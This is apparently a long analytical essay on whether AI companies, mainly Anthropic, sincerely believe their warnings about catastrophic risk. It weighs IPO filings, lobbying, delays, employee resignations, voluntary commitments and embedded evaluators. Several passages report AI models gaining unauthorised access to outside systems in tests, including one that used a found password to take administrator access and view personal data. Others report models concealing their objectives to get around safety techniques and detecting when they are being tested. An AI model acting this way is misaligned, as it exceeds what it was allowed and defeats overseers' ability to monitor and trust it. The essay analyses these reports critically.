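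Three days later the blogger Rod Trent called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), he wrote that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". He based his argument on timing and the company's history. Within days of the essay, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, the head of its alignment research had agreed with him, and the company had published a report on criminals' misuse of Claude. Trent saw all this as what Anthropic had been selling since 2021, when it set itself up as the safety-minded laboratory. Quartz had similarly called an earlier essay by Amodei partly a "positioning statement".

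Anthropic's warnings suit its brand, but a sincere company would have built the same brand. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of these events did not help Anthropic. The State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment research, wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That admission is unlikely to be marketing, because Anthropic sells itself on being careful.

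Big Technology, an industry newsletter, gives the main reply to the charge that the warnings were marketing. Politicians were using the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses, just when the companies had to grow quickly to justify their valuations. If the warnings were marketing, the newsletter concludes, they were a massive failure. Public warnings can also create legal trouble, because each one makes it easier to argue that a developer knew its models were dangerous. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit claiming that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

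This reply works better for employees than for Amodei, who can choose what he says and when with the company's interests in mind. There is also little sign so far that the warnings have hurt sales. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Nobody knows what it would have been without the warnings, so the figures do not show that the warnings increased sales either.

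Marketing could explain why a company would describe its product as dangerously powerful, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the company would ask for laws to slow that product down. To explain that request, critics must also claim that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself.

### Who gains from the rules Anthropic wants

Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions react too slowly to AI, comparing them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree. On 30 November he published a second part of his September essay. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the second part proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor, and a slower pace for the whole industry.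 The table shows who would probably gain from the most concrete of these and from two other policies Anthropic has supported.

| Proposal | Cost to Anthropic | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, tests and audits | Small, since it already publishes long reports on its models | Large developers, which can spread the expense over more sales |
| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Some secrecy, and the chance to keep embarrassing results quiet | The public, and any developer with less to hide than its rivals |
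| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to build the next one | Probably large, because Claude does much of its research | Developers just behind the leader, and any that the law cannot reach |
| Federal rules that replace state laws | Small, and it would avoid following many different laws | All large American developers |
| Limits on exports of advanced chips to China | Small, since it already refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies | American developers, at the expense of Chinese ones |

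Self-interest could explain most of these positions, but the waiting period is the hardest to explain that way. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A rule that kept Anthropic's newest model out of the company's own research for two or three months would slow that plan and let a competitor with a slightly older model catch up.

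But the rule would bind everyone, so supporting it is weak evidence of fear, as was OpenAI's call for national rules. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, made a related complaint about Anthropic's earlier promise to slow down if all its rivals did, saying that it "never has to be kept". For now, Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, with exemptions for work on alignment, security and safety. The company decides which work counts as safety, so an outsider has little chance of catching a breach.

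Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. According to a post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic lobbied against enforcement before harm occurs, mandatory safety plans, independent agencies and protection for whistleblowers. A draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress, which later leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the bill would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

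Critics accuse Anthropic both of frightening governments into strict rules to crush its rivals and of quietly lobbying for lax ones. These charges are hard to reconcile unless the company wants rules strict enough to burden small competitors but loose enough not to burden itself. The draft bill partly fits that description, but the waiting period does not. As with OpenAI's lobbying in Europe, a sincere company that also wanted to stay in business might have supported much the same mix of positions.

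### What caution has cost

Amodei answered Calvin by listing choices that he thought had been expensive for Anthropic, including delaying a model called Mythos, aggressively filtering biological information, supporting a California safety law, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and getting into a dispute with the Pentagon. He admitted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act.

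Anthropic's delay of Mythos is the closest a leading developer has come so far to sacrificing its lead. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is a long delay for a leading product in this industry, and much longer than OpenAI's 11-day pause in September.

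A company may also delay a large model because it lacks the computing power to serve many customers. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged underestimating how much computing power it would need. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sincere company would delay such a model with probability 0.4 and an insincere one with probability 0.1. An observer who initially put the probability of sincerity at 0.50 would raise it to 0.80 after seeing a delay. If a shortage raised the insincere company's probability of delay to 0.3, the observer would reach only 0.57. Independent testers such as the UK AI Security Institute can help establish whether a developer invented the danger by checking whether its model is as good at cyberattacks as claimed, but their results cannot show whether the developer delayed the model for safety or for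 lack of chips.

Fewer explanations of this kind fit the dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because this would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

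Anthropic told investors that the dispute could bring "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. The dispute may also have won the company some admirers among customers and engineers, so the net cost is uncertain. But a purely commercial company would not lightly defy a president who can cancel contracts. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will risk losing business to keep some of its stated limits. It is much less direct evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings about extinction, since a company could object to surveillance and autonomous weapons without believing that AI might escape human control.

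Anthropic has also delayed training. In November it said it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". It wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. The blog still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A company worried only about theft would also have had reason to delay, since the weights are its most valuable property.

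### What the company did not give up

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. According to *anthropic has solved alignment*, it replaced the promise with flexible "public goals" in the same week that it was refusing to yield to the Pentagon.

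Tech Trenches, in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, connects the change to money. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion, and another $65 billion in May at $965 billion. But the February round closed on the 12th, before the new policy appeared, so those investors bought in while the promise was still in force, though they may have known it would not last. The blog argues more convincingly that nobody had to lie for the promise to disappear, because competition had made it a disadvantage.

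In the two-player game, the players who promise to stop even if rivals keep going are the most frightened ones, who also think that their own racing adds to the danger. By withdrawing that promise, Anthropic showed that it is not such a player, or is no longer one. It may still be moderately afraid, or think that its presence makes the race safer. The withdrawal also shows that the promise never bound the company, because Anthropic could abandon it without a large enough penalty to deter it. Its remaining voluntary promises therefore deserve less weight.

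According to the post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic had already been quietly weakening the policy, for example by removing a commitment to plan for pauses. If this is accurate, the failure to announce the changes counts against Anthropic more than the changes themselves, because a company with good reasons for a change could have published them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The release is weak evidence against Amodei's sincerity, though critics saw it as proof that the essay was empty. He had not promised to stop releasing models, and he was asking the whole industry to slow down. He could also think the current models fairly safe and later ones dangerous. METR, an outside evaluator, questioned the methods of Anthropic's own risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz.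 The release does show that Amodei was not prepared to make Anthropic slow down first.

Anthropic used roughly 6 per cent of its research computing for safety work during one week that it sampled in July, according to *‘Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity’*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. This looks very low for a company whose chief executive sees at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. However, computing power is only one input, and a safety researcher who studies how a small model deceives people may need far less of it than a colleague who trains a large one. Anthropic also produced the figure itself and decided what to count as safety work. Without comparable figures from other developers, or for other weeks, it is hard to know whether 6 per cent is more or less than an indifferent company would use.

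A rising share would be more informative. On the day the stock began trading, Amodei said the company's talent would have to turn towards checking that its systems were safe "even more so than it has already". If Anthropic published the same figure every quarter, using the same definition, outsiders could see whether this happened.

### The prospectus as evidence

A company must file a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. The State of AI argues that Anthropic risked little by talking about extinction for five years, until it had to write the danger down in a prospectus that its officers and directors would sign. On this view, the prospectus should be better evidence of what Anthropic believes than any essay.

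The draft of Anthropic's IPO filing that Reuters saw in September devoted about 80 of its 261 main pages to risks, or 31 per cent. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks, or 14 per cent. Anthropic's public filing of 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

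American securities law gives companies a strong incentive to list many risks. If a prospectus omits something investors would have considered important and the shares later fall, investors can sue. Hardly anybody sues because a company warned too much. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The length of a risk section therefore reveals little about how dangerous a company's products are. By Mills's count, Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but Quantinuum's ran to 50,400, though nobody expects its quantum computers to cause human extinction.

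The warning about extinction is also weak evidence of sincere belief. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By September its employees had said so in public, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) was already speculating about how the lawyers would word it. Leaving the warning out would have been legally reckless even if every director considered it nonsense, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

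Because of legal pressure, the filing is poor evidence of what the directors believe, but fairly good evidence of the facts they know. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

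The company also admitted that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure their alignment as a result. It wrote that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which significantly limits what a safety test can establish. It added that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and that perhaps no single insurer could cover a catastrophe. A company that wanted to appear in full control would not have volunteered any of this, although its lawyers may have insisted on disclosure.

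### What investors heard and what the public heard

Amodei's essays and the prospectus describe the same dangers in different tones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought the company was playing down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound as normal as possible. The founders' letter to shareholders in the filing is gentler still. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes them as writing that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good".

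The delayed training run shows the difference most clearly. The prospectus included it among the things that might let competitors get ahead and cost the company revenue. After the listing, Amodei presented it to the public as a step towards pacing the frontier. Both descriptions can be true, since a delay that makes AI safer can also lose money, and the company had to disclose that financial risk in the prospectus.

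Amodei's promises were harder to reconcile with the prospectus. On the first day of trading he said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to have confidence in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let in embedded evaluators on its own but would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did. If Amodei's promise was sincere, the prospectus understated it to investors.

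The founders have less reason than most executives to blame shareholders if they break it. They jointly control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. They still face some pressure, because they need investors' money and a falling share price would make it more expensive to hire researchers.

After Claude broke into outside systems, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this claim. A company trying to frighten politicians into regulating its rivals would have had little reason to play down such a good example of the danger. But Amodei's September warning about swarms had compared the swarms to the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests, and a company has an obvious interest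 in describing a competitor's accident as a sign of catastrophe and its own as a configuration mistake. This gives reasonable grounds to suspect that Anthropic adjusts how alarming it sounds, but not to conclude that it made the danger up.

### How investors responded

Investors were not put off. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had projected. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record that beat the $75 billion SpaceX initially raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), on a day when American share indexes fell to their lowest in seven months. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because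 Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against the long-term benefit of humanity. If some did, enough others were willing to pay more than Anthropic had projected.

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares may still have believed its warnings. Suppose an investor sees a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, and otherwise expects an Anthropic share and a government bond to be worth $100 each. Extinction would make both worthless, so the risk lowers the expected value of each to $90 and gives the investor no reason to prefer the bond. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's own shares and bonds, which would "perform identically" if AI killed everyone. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and a fellow at MIT, told Channel 4 News that buying the shares felt like boarding "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before something worse happened.

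A pause, by contrast, would hurt Anthropic's shares but not the bond. If the investor saw a 10 per cent chance of a legal pause that would halve the share's value, its expected value would fall from $100 to $95. Talk of extinction therefore costs an AI company little on the stock market, but credible talk of a long pause could cost it a lot. The reply that Anthropic's warnings threaten its own business is much stronger for its calls to slow down than for its statements about extinction.

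Investors have had one small chance to show how they value a pause. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning its six-week training delay made headlines. Tech Trenches concluded that investors did not see the six weeks as a cost, but acknowledged that it could not tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay. MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, so many funds had to buy them regardless of the essay.

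## Pledges, employees' warnings and denials across the AI industry

Anthropic's delays and refusals are hard to interpret, partly because no other company faced quite the same choices. In 2023 and 2024, however, 16 companies made the same eight promises about AI to the White House, so researchers could compare what each did afterwards. Employees of several AI companies have also issued warnings, and some made personal sacrifices to do so, while some of the industry's most powerful executives have called the fear of extinction nonsense.

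### The same promises from 16 companies

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more, among them the chipmaker Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, and report on risks. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

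In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from their text. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

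The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it also had the least time. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but its scores for individual companies imply the lower figure.) The companies averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had an arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the government.

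These scores measure visible compliance, so a company that guarded its weights well but told nobody scored zero, just like one that left them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some secrecy about security is sensible. But at least one company disclosed something on each of the three indicators about weights, so the others could probably have said more.

Some scores were also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. Every company reported what its model could do, which it would have done anyway to sell the model.

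The scores are even weaker evidence of belief. A company that did not fear AI could still keep all its promises because it wanted to please the government, and a frightened company might neglect some that had little to do with its fears. Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has attacked talk of AI doom, scored 67 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies, but the six included the largest developers, to which the promises applied most directly.

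The study is more useful for judging how far to trust new promises. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The average company could show that it had kept only about half of the earlier commitments, so signing the new document is weak evidence of what a company will do.

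### Employees who stay and sign

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that there was "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, akrolsmir (2026), made a copy of the list of signatories that day, which contains 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous.

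Anthropic employees risked almost nothing by signing the statement. Amodei and four other co-founders signed it, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported, and the company publicly backed it the same day. OpenAI also endorsed it. Employees of either company who wanted to please management had a reason to sign.

At Meta, by contrast, signing put employees at odds with Zuckerberg. He posted his opposition on the day the statement appeared, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising oversight were themselves more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a Chinese report. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed. Signing against an employer's position is better evidence of belief than signing in line with it, although Zhao may have risked little because a chief scientist is hard to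 replace.

The anonymous signatures are ambiguous evidence of sincerity. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some expected trouble at work. Because they were anonymous, they risked little by signing, but they cannot have done it for publicity.

The statement never mentions extinction, so people could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks, but he still concluded that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some surely are, but the signatures alone are not enough to show this.

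They also do not show how common the concern is. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites a film's estimate that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence. If that is roughly right, fewer than 6 per cent of them had signed on the first day. Many of the others may never have seen the statement.

### Employees who leave

Leaving an AI company can cost an employee much more than signing a pledge. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares he had already earned. OpenAI later said that it would not take back vested shares. His expected loss still matters more than the outcome for judging his sincerity, because he decided before he knew that OpenAI would relent.

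Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). He therefore gave up his whole stake while the company was preparing to go public. The stake's value is not publicly known.

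He kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked from 2023. When a Stanford professor asked him in November why he had not given those up too, he answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The answer damaged his moral authority, but it makes his earlier sacrifice a more convincing signal, because giving up shares is harder for somebody who likes money. His OpenAI shares give him a reason to keep quiet, since the slowdown he wants would probably reduce their value.

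Coxon also gained publicity by leaving. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and in October he testified at a New York City Council hearing. Big Technology points to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at groups that lobby against AI as rewards for speaking out. One of the bills before the council would pay whistleblowers a share of fines recovered from AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Kokotajlo now runs an organisation called the AI Futures Project.

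However, few resignations attract this much attention, and Coxon could not have counted on it. He has also said that he is not sure he was right to leave and might return to an AI company, which would be an odd admission from someone trying to build a career as a critic. His decision was not fully independent of Kokotajlo's. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reported that the two met before Coxon resigned and that Kokotajlo encouraged him.

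### Why frightened people may join an AI company

Coxon moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. If many of his colleagues did the same, they may have been afraid before they joined. If 10 per cent of researchers in a field feared extinction, and they were five times as likely as the rest to join a company known for caution, about 36 per cent of its staff would be afraid, even if none of them had learned anything alarming at work.

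This makes employees' fear weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't cast doubt on their sincerity, since people who chose an employer because of a fear presumably have that fear. Selection also works in the other direction, because some of the most frightened researchers refuse to work for AI companies and others leave.

Testimony about a change of mind is harder to explain by selection. Coxon joined OpenAI as an ordinary pretraining researcher and says he grew worried as models improved faster than he expected. His own account is the only evidence observers have of when the worry began.

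### What employees know about their leaders

Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reported Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but admit their fear in private. If he is right, their public warnings understate their fear, whereas one would expect marketing to exaggerate it. But he named nobody, and in four months at Anthropic he may have heard little from Amodei himself. Similarly, Gordievsky could report in 1983 what KGB headquarters demanded but not what the Politburo thought.

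Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported part of the claim. He wrote that Coxon was correct that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His statement is good evidence of his own belief but weaker evidence of what the others he included in "we" believe.

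In Coxon's account, which Yeniçağ published in Turkish in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but thought they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. An employee who wanted only to attack Anthropic would be unlikely to credit it with the better understanding. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, though he feared that it would.

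By November Coxon was saying that AI companies pay only "lip service" to slowing down, to stop their employees from leaving in large numbers. This is compatible with his earlier claim, since an executive may privately fear AI and still call for a slowdown mainly to keep frightened staff. But the claim about lip service deserves less weight, because Coxon had to infer the companies' motives for their public statements, whereas he could hear executives express fear.

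Other employees' silence is poor evidence that they are unconcerned. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, as The Hill reported. Six withheld their names. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak, though as a dismissed employee he has an obvious grievance.

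Employees cannot settle how great the danger is. At the New York hearing, Coxon said it was more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. When the council's speaker asked the companies to quantify the worst case, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said, "I don't know," and added that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable (Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). Coxon had inside knowledge of the technology but no agreed method for turning it into a probability.

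### Executives who deny the danger

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Axios (2026) in July that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". Nvidia's sales depend on AI companies continuing to train models on its chips, so Huang would probably have said much the same even if he had been privately worried. His denial is therefore weak evidence of what he believes, though Nvidia's commercial interest does not show that he is insincere, any more than Anthropic's brand shows that Amodei is.

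Some of Huang's arguments would be useful to him whether or not AI was dangerous. He told Axios that overreaction could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive position. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* reported that he called the "doomer narrative" "extremely hurtful" on a podcast. These are reasons to discourage alarm, but they have no bearing on whether it is justified. Direct Message News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (2026) reported that he also suggested some companies could benefit from regulation written in their favour. That is a fair point about Anthropic and OpenAI, but Nvidia could also benefit from having no regulation.

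Huang did offer one argument about the danger itself. He said on the same podcast that no researchers had any reasonable ability to create "god AI", which he thought might arrive only in the very distant future. In 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* reported that he and Amodei agreed that AI would soon be smarter than humans. The two views are compatible, because a machine could be smarter than people without being all-powerful. But people might still lose control of such a machine, so the remoteness of "god AI" does not make the danger nonsense.

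He has described other people's motives in different ways. In spring 2026 he said that those who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to be helpful, although he expected their predictions to backfire (Ma, 2026). In September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that talk about cybersecurity came from an industry preparing to launch products, and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). He may have meant different people each time. If not, he had either changed his mind or told investors something that suited them better.

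Sceptics with less money at stake tend to make more modest claims. The newsletter Big Technology calls the published probabilities of extinction guesswork and, for now, science fiction, but it accepts that many people in Silicon Valley are sincerely afraid and says it would be unwise to dismiss their fears completely. Big Technology also has interests, since it sells sponsorship to technology companies and needs readers, but those interests do not obviously favour this middle position. Its scepticism is therefore easier to take at face value than Huang's.

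Private documents could support a denial, just as they can support a warning. If Nvidia's executives had asked specialists to examine the danger, received a reassuring answer and repeated it to each other, that would be good evidence that Huang meant what he said. If nobody at Nvidia had asked about the danger, his denial might still be sincere, but it would deserve little weight as a judgement about AI.

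Executives who deny the danger could also make a promise that would be expensive only if they were wrong. For example, a company could agree to pay $10 billion if, before 2031, independent investigators confirmed that an AI system had escaped and survived for a month on computers from which nobody could remove it. A chief executive who put the chance of this at 1 per cent would expect to lose $100 million, and one who privately put it at 30 per cent would expect to lose $3 billion. The promise would have to cover an event less severe than extinction, because nobody could collect the money after extinction.

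### Making company statements easier to check

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who has worked at OpenAI, wrote *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* before the American election of November 2024. He argued that outsiders need strong evidence that a developer will not accidentally cause a catastrophe, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it is not planning deliberate harm. Without such evidence, he thought, rivals would distrust each other and cut corners to keep up.

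Information that would reassure outsiders may also expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Arms inspectors have faced the same problem. Brundage noted that rival states have inspected each other's nuclear weapons facilities, and that inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without taking their commercial secrets. For AI, he suggested neutral auditors who could confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence behind it. He also proposed rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, but warned that badly designed rewards might encourage people to create wrongdoing in order to report it.

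On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised embedded evaluators, who would resemble Brundage's auditors and have access like an employee's. Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that by 15 October six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and the terms differ a good deal.

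| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
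| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
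| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat. They have reason to resent OpenAI, but the agreements' short terms and narrow scope support their complaint. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen access.

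Anthropic has kept its promise more fully, at least with METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions, which makes an embarrassing result harder to hide. An insincere company would have preferred SecureBio's terms for everyone. But Anthropic did not offer all this freely, since Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

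Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is less reassuring. Anthropic says it wants evaluators who do not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An evaluator that could lose other business with a developer has a reason to soften its findings. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from a developer depends on it for continued access.

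Evaluators are also limited by their methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test setting. Coxon told Mills that models detect when they are being tested. An evaluator may therefore be unable to say whether a model is safe, even with full access and freedom to publish.

It is much easier to check whether a company's public statements match what its employees tell each other. An embedded evaluator could compare a company's internal warnings with its press releases within months, without waiting for a lawsuit or for an archive to open. This requires access to internal messages and staff, which METR has at Anthropic and the evaluators at OpenAI mostly lack. Executives who know outsiders may read their messages will probably write more carefully, so messages from before anyone promised to let evaluators in may be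 the most revealing.
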